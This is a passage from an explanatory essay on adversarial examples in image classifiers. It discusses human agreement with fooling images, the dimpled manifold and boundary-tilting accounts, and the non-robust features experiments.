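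Dujmović and colleagues disputed how much agreement there was. For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported the share of people who scored above chance. With 48 labels to choose from, that share was about 90 per cent, but a person needed only two matches in 48 to count. By Dujmović's calculation, about 45 per cent of blindfolded people would pass. The average agreement is much more modest:

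| Images | Choice offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random label | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits, original excluded | 16% | 11% |

Agreement was no higher when Zhou and Firestone dropped the guessing game and simply asked "What is this?", again with 48 labels.

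Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments with about 200 people each. In one, people saw ten of the abstract patterns and chose between the network's label and three others that shared some visible feature with the image. For instance, a network had called one glowing orange curve a volcano, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. People seem to have been ruling out labels that plainly did not fit, rather than recognising the object the network had named.

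Agreement was even lower for static-like images. The researchers generated new ones that networks labelled with more than 99 per cent confidence, and asked people which of three contained a named object. People performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's eight static images may have been easier because, as they mention, a close look often reveals a small object-like shape near the centre.

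People would not settle on a particular class for most of these images, and their answers depend heavily on which labels they are offered. We would expect this if the no-label version of the argument were right, but the experiments didn't let people answer that none of the labels fits, which is presumably what most would say first.

### The missing answer

A sensible person who is shown a screen of static and asked which of ten animals it is will answer "none of these". Participants in these experiments did not have that option, and neither do most classifiers. A typical classifier with ten classes must give them probabilities that add up to 1, even for static. The closest it can get to declining is to give each class 10 per cent, and ordinary training does not teach it to do that for static.

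Zhou and Firestone connect this to a distinction that people make easily. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to pick the best match from its list of labels, so it can't express the difference. Neither can people in a forced-choice experiment, so 74 per cent agreement on whether a pattern is more like a bagel or a pinwheel doesn't show that anyone takes it for a bagel.

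Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, showed people artificial digit-like images and asked "Is this image a digit?", which allowed them to say no. After excluding careless participants, they had 276 people and about seven answers for each of 19,878 images. The share of people who said yes varied gradually with the image, and a network trained on these answers predicted it well, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The participants had first done ten practice rounds with the right answers provided, so the researchers had taught them part of the standard. Even so, people could evidently apply it to thousands of new images.

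Wei and colleagues took images that passed as digits but lay near networks' decision boundaries, and asked 246 people which digit each one showed. People noticeably disagreed about more than half of the images. An image can therefore clearly be a digit even when it is unclear which digit it is. These doubtful cases resemble the vagueness of "tall" more than Waismann's open texture, since people can see where the doubt lies and judge how doubtful each case is.

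Saying that static is "not a cat" applies the concept "cat" to it. The answer "none of these" is therefore not an admission that the concept does not apply, though a defender of the no-label version might read it that way. If static had no correct label at all, "not a cat" would be no more correct than "cat", which hardly anyone would accept. On this reasoning, a network that is 99 per cent sure that static is a robin has made an error, even though the image is very far from the manifold.

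It is less clear how much we can infer from the error about what the network learned. Reznik and colleagues point out that classifiers are trained to tell classes of object apart, not to tell them from arbitrary non-objects, so they regard unrecognisable images as a less direct test of a classifier's boundaries between classes. The designer provided no correct label for these images, so the wrong label is hardly a fault in the network. Its high confidence is more of a fault, because it could have spread its probabilities more evenly. Under Salvatore and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, for example, even a network without a "none" label can leave static outside every class by giving each class a probability below 0.9.

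Fooling images also suggest reversing the usual test. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers large changes that leave the network's answer the same, and describes it as an open question whether resistance to small attacks carries over to these. A classifier could pass every test with faint noise and still label an image a panda long after people have stopped seeing one in it.

### Have people simply seen more?

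People have seen grainy photographs, fogged windows, cartoons, bad television reception and cracked screens, so a noisy panda may be a familiar kind of image to them even if it lies off ImageNet's manifold. If so, their confident answers about it do not show that human concepts extend beyond experience.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a typical training set contains static pictures selected by photographers, while people learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world. They also cite evidence that networks trained on larger collections resist adversarial attacks better. Differences in experience may partly explain why people cope with noise that defeats networks, though the researchers also list differences in goals and in the wiring of the brain.

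But for images near a data set's manifold, the objection supports the undetermined-label version rather than the no-label version. It keeps the premise that a concept gets its content from things that occur, but admits that noisy pictures do occur. If the relevant manifold is everything people see, then being off the manifold of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is no reason to think that an image lacks a correct label. A classifier trained only on clean photographs, however, may not have had the chance people had to learn that graininess doesn't turn a panda into a gibbon.

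The exact pattern that an attack adds to a photograph is new to everyone, but people treat it as another kind of graininess, generalising from familiar noise to unfamiliar noise. It is also unclear whether this ability comes from experience or from the way human vision works. The experiments cannot be used to separate the two explanations, since presumably all the participants had grown up with pictures and screens.

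In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, people's guesses improved over just eight trials, which is a small sign that experience matters far from the manifold. The participants may have been learning to see robins in static, or only learning which images the machine tended to label as robins.

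## What is the dimpled manifold model, and how well is it supported?

The dimpled manifold model, which Shamir and colleagues proposed in 2021 and revised in 2022, describes where a trained network's decision boundary lies. According to the model, the boundary runs very close to the whole manifold of natural images and bends slightly around the training images to leave each one on its correct side. A very short step off the manifold would then carry any natural image across the boundary. If this is right, a network could be easy to fool even though it had learned to sort natural images correctly.

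### From a wall to a dimpled sheet

Talks on adversarial examples often include a drawing of two kinds of points on a flat page, separated by a curve. If the two kinds are pictures of cats and pictures of guacamole, changing a cat's label means moving it across the page towards the guacamole. The drawing makes it puzzling that a tiny move is enough and that the altered cat doesn't look more like guacamole.

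Shamir and colleagues add a third dimension to this drawing. Natural images now lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue training examples alternating on it like the squares of a chessboard. When the researchers trained a network on such data, the boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, passing just below the red examples and just above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls between red and blue squares that one might expect.

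They explain this shape by following the boundary through training. Before training, the network's weights are random, so the boundary might pass well above some part of the sheet, in which case everything in that part is labelled blue. The blue examples there are already correct and don't move the boundary, while each red example pushes it down towards the sheet. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue examples push it up. The researchers call this the clinging phase, and it usually takes only a few epochs (passes through the training data). In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops many small bends around individual examples.

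The model's other main claim is that the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. For given scores on the sheet, a steeper change makes the dimples shallower. Suppose the network's score at height z above the sheet is h + s·z, where h is the score on the sheet, s is the steepness, and a positive score means red. The boundary lies where the score is zero, at z = −h/s. If h is 1 at the red examples and −1 at the blue ones, and s is 20, the boundary passes 0.05 below the red examples and 0.05 above the blue ones. If s were 2, the dimples would be ten times as deep.

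So a steep gradient and a boundary close to the manifold are largely the same property, and evidence for one is not independent support for the other. Classifier B from the three-coordinate world is a simple example, with a boundary that is never more than 0.05 from the plane of natural images.

### What the model explains

The perturbations are tiny because a short vertical step changes the classifier's score a lot. They don't resemble the target class because they run at right angles to the direction in which images of that class lie. Shamir and colleagues add that a random unit vector in such a direction has a value of only around 1/√n in each of its n coordinates, or about 0.02 for CIFAR-10, so it looks like faint noise.

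The explanation of why perturbations look noisy is only partly convincing. In an appendix, the researchers observe that perturbations look much less random when the attack limits their straight-line length. Under that limit, they follow the outline of the object and spread around it like a halo. The attack used for the famous panda picture produces even noise because it changes every coordinate by the same maximum amount, including those that hardly affect the answer. The noisy look therefore comes partly from the size limit and is poor evidence that perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold.

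The model also accounts for the common finding that robust networks are less accurate. With a gentler slope, the dimples have to be deeper, so the boundary must turn more sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes and may miss some of them. The researchers use the same geometry to explain why networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images do surprisingly well.

The model implies that the network sorts natural images correctly. The vast regions above and below the manifold contain what the researchers call "pseudo-images", which the network labels "cat" or "guacamole" although they don't look like what the label names. An ordinary adversarial example made from a cat is a pseudo-image of guacamole. In the algebra above, the training labels constrain h, the score on the sheet, but leave s largely free.

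This fits the undetermined-label version of the argument about off-manifold tests. It doesn't support the no-label version, because people still call the altered picture a cat, and the network is wrong to call it guacamole. It also doesn't make the learned concept normal, because if a concept includes every input that gets the label, this network's concept of guacamole includes an enormous number of cat pictures.

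### An earlier account: boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed the kind of tilted boundary seen in the two-coordinate example. They were arguing against Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly in spaces with many dimensions. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·m·n. When n is large, input changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

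Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to the score. To check, they enlarged MNIST pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives about 51 times as many inputs. A linear classifier had the same error rate of 2.7 per cent at both sizes, and the perturbations that fooled it were just as visible. They also made pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and the only way to flip its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which also changes the true class.

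More recent evidence suggests that dimension plays a larger role. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested many image collections and network designs and consistently found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grew. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Tanay and Griffin's test covered only one kind of linear classifier and two digits, so it does not contradict this finding, but it does show that extra pixels alone need not make a classifier fragile.

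Their own explanation starts with the fact that a flat boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary and still separate the classes. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the classification of only 0.2 per cent of the data, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point, because the distance shrinks with the cosine of the angle.

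Tilting and dimpling are closely related. In the formula h + s·z, a score h that rises steadily across the sheet gives a tilted plane, and a score that alternates between red and blue examples gives dimples. Shamir and colleagues say their two-dimensional simulation looks like tilting if one zooms in on the region between two points.

The accounts differ more on the cause. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, where a classifier picks up chance patterns in its training data. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights) produced strongly tilted boundaries. Very strong regularisation moved the boundary back towards the one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. Shamir and colleagues instead think training favours steep perpendicular gradients because these gradients make the examples easier to separate.

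### The boundary during training

In their simulations, Shamir and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 4,000 units on points along a line in two-dimensional space and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the boundary moved very close to the data in the first few epochs, then bent gently around the examples over the rest of the 200 epochs. The simulations show that training can produce this sequence, but the researchers could not draw the boundary of a network that classifies photographs.

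"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" reports the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of a 50-layer network as it trained. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. A fast clinging phase followed by a slow dimpling phase would produce this pattern. The drop was smaller than in the simulations because the boundary of an untrained network in so many dimensions already lies close to the images.

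The measurement is also compatible with other boundary shapes, since a tilted boundary would come closer to the test images too. The researchers measured distance only from test images, so they could not tell whether the boundary follows the manifold between those images, as the model requires.

The best-known critique of the paper is a 74-minute video released in June 2021 by Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning research on YouTube. It concerns the first version of the paper. Kilcher offers an alternative that he calls the "Stretchy Feature Model" and questions whether the paper refutes the picture that Goodfellow used in lectures. He presents these views as his own opinion. He also published code to replicate the simulations.

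### Attacks on and off an autoencoder's manifold

The evidence from real images comes from three versions of a PGD attack, each stopped as soon as the label changed. The first could move in any direction. The second projected each step onto the flat approximation to the autoencoder's manifold, and the third projected each step onto the directions perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues report the average straight-line length of the perturbations in an appendix. The last column below, added here as a benchmark, gives the ratio expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction.

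| Images | Any direction | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold length ÷ any-direction length | Ratio for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Preventing the attack from moving along the manifold made almost no difference, but confining it to the manifold made the perturbation four to six times as long. The shortest path to the decision boundary therefore leads off the manifold, as the dimpled manifold model predicts.

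But a classifier with no preference for off-manifold directions would give much the same result. A gradient pointing in a random direction has only about √(k/n) of its length along a k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space, so an attack confined to the manifold would need a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted attack. The measured ratio exceeded this benchmark only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was about half the benchmark. The researchers suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can handle it.

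They also measured how much of the change in the network's scores came from the on-manifold part of the unrestricted perturbations. It was 8 per cent for MNIST, 4 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 2 per cent for ImageNet. These small shares add little support for the model, because they are close to what the lengths of the perturbations' parts already imply. When a perturbation follows the gradient, the share of the effect due to one part is the square of the ratio of that part's length to the whole perturbation's length. The measured lengths therefore give about 7, 3 and 3 per cent.

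Even given the benchmark, the experiment shows that real networks, unlike classifier A, have not learned to ignore everything off the manifold. If they had, their gradients would lie entirely along the manifold, and off-manifold attacks on them would fail. But the experiment doesn't show that training makes them especially steep in off-manifold directions.

The on-manifold perturbations also looked different. When an attack turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part of the change darkened pieces of the loops and began to open them. An on-manifold attack that turned a plane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. Some of this is expected, since a decoder trained on pictures can only make changes that resemble parts of pictures. But the changes also tended to make the image look more like the target class, which suggests that the classifier's outputs along the manifold depend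 at least partly on features that people use.

### Is the autoencoder's manifold good enough?

The experiments depend on autoencoders that reproduce images rather poorly. The average distance between an image and its rebuilt version was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, according to Shamir and colleagues. On ImageNet, that is about 260 times the length of the adversarial perturbation. Using the rebuilt image's flat approximation at the original therefore requires the manifold to have nearly the same orientation at both places. (The paper also gives mean squared errors, which imply distances at least ten times smaller. Even those would be longer than the perturbations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

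The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. An attack that turns a plane into a bird might have followed a shorter on-manifold route if the autoencoder had also been trained on birds. The longer attacks may also have drifted off the curved manifold because they followed a flat approximation of it.

The ImageNet result poses a different problem for the model. An on-manifold perturbation of length 0.849, spread over 150,528 coordinates, changes each one by about half a brightness step, which the researchers acknowledge is too small to see. Taken at face value, the result means that an invisible change along the manifold made the network label a shark "goldfish", so the network had not classified the images on the manifold correctly after all.

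A defender of the dimpled manifold model could answer that the autoencoder's manifold is too large. It has 3,584 dimensions, while Pope and colleagues estimated at most 43 for ImageNet, so many of its directions may lead away from natural images. That may well be true, but then the experiment did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold attacks.

Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem by using images whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image is a drawing of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a short list of numbers. It can also compute the correct label from those numbers, even after an attack changes them. After training on 66 million drawings, a 34-layer network classified 98.75 per cent of test drawings correctly.

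They then changed the pixels of the network's inputs in ways that were very hard to see, which cut its accuracy to 12.86 per cent. When they instead changed the underlying numbers, so that the result was always a genuine drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8 per cent. They tried nine sizes of this on-manifold attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, so it did not fail merely because the changes were too small.

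This supports the model's central claim better than the autoencoder experiments do, because it shows that a network can classify images on a manifold almost perfectly and still fail nearly everywhere just outside it. But few classifiers of photographs have such ideal conditions. When Kindermans and Staats trained the same network on about 33,000 drawings, it misclassified more than 10 per cent of test drawings even without an attack.

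Researchers have found many classifier errors on approximate manifolds of photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold in two ways and reported that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, suggesting that the off-manifold explanation may be imperfect. This seems to conflict with the distances Shamir reported, though the result may depend heavily on the approximation and on how each study limits its attacks. Salvatore and colleagues argue that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since Stutz and colleagues also found them on the manifold.

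The objection works against any claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold. The dimpled manifold model doesn't depend on that claim, because it is meant to explain why the nearest adversarial examples lie off the manifold. However, the model can no longer include the idea that networks trained to classify photographs make hardly any mistakes on the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) goes further, attributing the vulnerability itself to classes that are hard to separate along the manifold.

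### Where do the steep gradients come from?

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved that steep perpendicular gradients can arise without training contributing to them. Melamed also co-proposed the dimpled manifold model. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and returns that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, with those weights held fixed. The data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, which leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused.

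Training cannot change the hidden units' weights in the unused directions, for the same reason that it could not change the weight on x2 in the two-coordinate example. These weights keep their random starting values. At any point in the data subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient is therefore very likely to have a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

where k is the number of units that are active (not outputting zero) at that point. If half the units are active and 99 per cent of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.5.

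A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that a short step reaches the boundary, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perpendicular perturbation flips the label, and they bound its length. The perturbation has the same direction for every data point in one class and the opposite direction for every data point in the other, much like the "up" and "down" of the three-dimensional picture.

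The second proof requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units, at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and a natural logarithm, this allows at most eight hidden units. The researchers call the requirement a technical limitation of their method. The bound is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and contribute against the current label, it allows a perturbation whose length is about 45 times the network's score, while a typical input in their scaling has a length of about 55. The theorem is more useful for showing how the perturbation depends on the number of unused dimensions than for predicting its length in a real network.

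Smaller starting weights should make the network more robust, because training leaves the perpendicular weights unchanged and the gradient in the unused directions is proportional to the scale of the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used random points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace needed longer perturbations. Attacks along the subspace needed perturbations of about the same length as with larger starting weights.

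This result fits the leftover-weights explanation better than Shamir's suggestion that networks develop steep perpendicular gradients because these make training easier. If training created the steep gradients, it would presumably have done so even when the initial weights were small.

The theorem also shows how a three-dimensional picture can mislead. In Shamir's simulation with a plane, the plane lies at height 0.5, so the third coordinate is 0.5 for every example and training changes the weights on it. A flat sheet that misses the origin has only one perpendicular direction along which training changes the weights. In three dimensions the plane has no other perpendicular direction, but in 3,072 dimensions there would be thousands of others, and the weights along those would keep their starting values. The simulation therefore shows training moving the boundary along a direction that is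 an exception in larger spaces.

Regularisation should help too. If each training step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, then T steps multiply the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ)^T. Shamir's MNIST classifier had η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 and trained for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink the leftover weights by only about 1 per cent. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are common values for CIFAR-10, 60,000 steps would shrink them by 95 per cent. Networks trained roughly like this are still easy to fool, so leftover weights are probably not the whole explanation.

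Real images also don't leave any large set of directions completely unused. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5 per cent spread over the other 2,856. Training can adjust the weights in those directions a little, which also meets the conditions for Tanay and Griffin's tilting. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) points out that nobody can count the off-manifold dimensions of a real dataset exactly, and that a flat approximation to a curved manifold may count some of them as on-manifold. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to curved manifolds.

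### More than one way up

In the three-dimensional picture, each image has one short route to the boundary, straight up or straight down. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many routes from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. They also tried random combinations of these directions.

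As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed small between those directions. In ordinarily trained networks, even the fiftieth perturbation was still too small to notice. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. This counts against an older suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy scattered pockets, and it is consistent with both the tilting and dimpling explanations, in which the boundary is close nearly everywhere.

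It also suggests that a nearly flat sheet is too simple a picture. From a point near a flat boundary, only one direction leads straight to it, and every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes, an image could have at most nine such boundaries, which would account for nine mutually perpendicular short routes but not fifty, so the boundaries must curve around the image in many directions. Paiton and colleagues did find more curvature at boundary points near adversarial examples than at points between two test images.

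They did not estimate a manifold, so their work does not directly test whether the boundary follows one. But if Pope's estimate that the CIFAR-10 manifold has at most 26 dimensions is right, at least 24 of the 50 dimensions they explored must be perpendicular to the manifold. They also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary. This finding is easier to reconcile with the conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that such training removes tilting than with Shamir's claim that it deepens the dimples.

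### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even when they have different designs and started from different random weights. Shamir and colleagues call this the main problem their model leaves open. They hope the explanation lies in the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for every network.

Leftover weights make transfer harder to explain. Two networks that start from independent random weights have independent leftover gradients. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A perturbation that follows one network's leftover gradient would therefore change the other's score only about 2 per cent as much. Yet the faint noise in Veerabadran's experiments strongly influenced even a network that was not used to make it.

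The shape of a flat manifold cannot close this gap, because it does not distinguish one perpendicular direction from another. Curvature in the manifold, or the slight variation of real images around it, might favour certain directions. In either case, separately trained networks would be sensitive to the same off-manifold patterns because they had learned from similar images, and the steepness would not depend only on their starting weights.

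## Do off-manifold perturbations carry information about the natural classes?

If the patterns that fool separately trained networks help predict the class of natural images, the networks could have learned them from the data. An error caused by such a pattern would then reveal part of what a classifier has learned. An error caused by a pattern unrelated to natural images can only reveal behavior that training did not determine.

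### Directions in which images hardly vary

A direction in which natural images never vary, like x2 in the classifier x1 + 100·x2, cannot help predict their class. But a direction in which they vary only slightly can predict the class very well if the classes differ along it by more than the images vary within each class.

Suppose that x1 averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, and that x2 averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two vary independently within each class. Only 0.025 per cent of the total variance is in x2, so a method that keeps only high-variance directions would discard it and describe the data as a line. Yet the sign of x2 gives the right class 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the sign of x1.

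*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses data of this kind. When the classes have normal distributions and the coordinates are independent, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its class average divided by its variance. Here that is x1 + 200·x2, which is right 98.7 per cent of the time. Lowering x2 by a little over 0.025 flips its answer at the average positive point. This classifier resembles x1 + 100·x2, but its large weight on x2 comes from the data, and setting that weight to zero would cut accuracy to 84 per cent.

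Off-manifold directions can also carry information if the manifold is curved. At the top of a circle, the vertical direction is perpendicular to the curve, but at the sides it runs along the curve. Similarly, adding a pattern to one image can move it off the manifold even though the amount of that pattern varies across the data set. The argument from zero variance rules out useful off-manifold directions only if the manifold is flat and the data lie exactly on it.

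### Training on mislabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations carry information about the classes. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on natural images with correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture of a dog with faint noise might now carry the label "cat".
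4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the new training images have the wrong label. The researchers ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. In one version, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat".

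| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features, which predict the class in natural images but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation.

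They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker lowers y·f(x) as far as possible for each image. In the example above, an attacker who can move each point by 0.04 lowers the average for x1 from 1 to 0.96, so x1 is robust. The average for x2 falls from 0.02 to −0.02, so x2 is useful but not robust.

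The version with fixed targets is the better test, because with random targets a new network can still learn from some visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make its average product with the label zero, but a perturbation of 0.1 towards each label raises the average to 0.1. A new network could learn the visible feature from this small correlation. When every cat gets the label "dog" and vice versa, the average starts at −1 and the perturbation raises it only to −0.9. The visible feature then points to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing.

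The result is well established. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who were at first sceptical later replicated and extended it.

Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that non-robust features explain why adversarial examples transfer. They trained five network designs on images relabelled with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that the smallest perturbations for different images share a few directions, and takes this as a sign that classifiers mainly exploit simple, brittle features of the data. The shared directions are weaker evidence, because Melamed and colleagues showed that leftover starting weights can also produce a perturbation that works for a whole class.

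None of this shows directly that the off-manifold part of a perturbation carries information about the natural classes. Ilyas and colleagues did not separate their perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, so the new network might have learned from the small on-manifold part. A direct test would remove that part before training the new network.

### Does a shifted manifold explain the result?

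Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment without appealing to non-robust features. In their model, the first network's boundary passes ε below the pictures of cats and ε above the pictures of guacamole. The attack moves each cat picture down by 2ε, to ε below the boundary, and each guacamole picture up by 2ε. The perturbed images form a warped manifold.

The second network's boundary first clings to this new manifold and then bends to fit the new labels. It has to pass above the lowered cats, now labeled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamoles. If it passes each at a distance of ε, it ends up where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies the original images correctly. Shamir and colleagues call this a simpler interpretation but say it does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.

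The two-coordinate classifier shows a gap in this explanation. The natural points are (1, 0), labelled plus, and (−1, 0), labelled minus. An attack on x1 + 100·x2 moves them to about (1, −0.02) and (−1, 0.02). Relabelling makes the first minus and the second plus, and a new classifier has to fit these two points.

The rules x1 + 100·x2 and −x1 both fit the relabelled points, with the same scores of −1 and 1. On natural data, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. A third rule, x2 alone, also fits the relabelled points but gives every natural point a score of zero. The relabelled data give no reason to prefer any of the three rules.

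The outcome therefore depends on which solution training finds. Among linear rules that give each training example a score of at least 1 towards its label, the one with the smallest weights is almost exactly −x1 + 0.02·x2. Its weight vector has a length of about 1, compared with about 100 for x1 + 100·x2. Gradient descent on a linear classifier, starting from zero weights, also moves towards this rule, because both examples push the weights in the direction (−1, 0.02). With this rule, the new classifier would get every natural point wrong.

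Shamir and colleagues' explanation requires the second network to tend to learn a steep boundary that stays close to the shifted points. Their simulations show such a boundary, but on a chessboard of alternating classes, where vertical walls between the squares would be complicated. With two well-separated groups, a single wall is simpler. The explanation may still be right for deep networks, but this tendency has to be established separately.

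In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objects to the argument for non-robust features on the grounds that every data set has them by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because each robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. For example, if x2 is zero on all natural data, then x1 + 100·x2 equals x1 there, but a small change to x2 changes the sum a lot. The sum therefore counts as a non-robust feature, although x2 carries no information.

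Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows features that mix a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, but they argue that their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. If the features were mixtures, the attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on natural images. They assume the new network would learn something like −x1, whereas Shamir and colleagues assume it would learn something like x1 + 100·x2.

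### Can a network learn from another network's mistakes?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this kind of learning does not require perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1 per cent test accuracy, then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test set.

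Wallace describes this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. In a stranger example, one network learned to recognise handwritten digits and then classified pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on those pictures and labels, classified 91 per cent of real test digits correctly. The labels carried information about the first network, including what it had learned about digits.

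A smaller experiment is closer to the case of x1 + 100·x2. Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained a network to fit them all. A second network, trained on the first one's adversarial examples with the wrong labels, recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, where guessing would give about 16. So a network can sometimes reconstruct another's boundary from relabelled adversarial examples even when that boundary reflects no feature of the classes. This supports the geometric explanation in principle, although 32 points in two dimensions are much simpler than photographs.

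Engstrom and colleagues reply that feature distillation is the same as their own hypothesis. If the adversarial examples had relied on features useless for natural images, a network distilled from them would have learned those features and done badly. This reasonably explains the CIFAR-10 result, where the new network did well on unseen photographs, but it fits Wallace's random labels less well.

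### How perturbations can contain the training data

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) helps to explain mathematically when the new network succeeds. It analyses a simple network with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on two classes of images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Training gives this network a flat decision boundary. The best attack on this boundary adds a weighted sum of all the training images, with plus signs for the target class and minus signs for the other. Such a sum can contain information about the classes even when it looks like noise.

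They then prove that the score of a network trained on the relabelled images has the same sign as the sum of two terms. One term comes from the images with their wrong labels. The other comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the first network's score, so the two networks give the same answer wherever the perturbation term is larger in magnitude.

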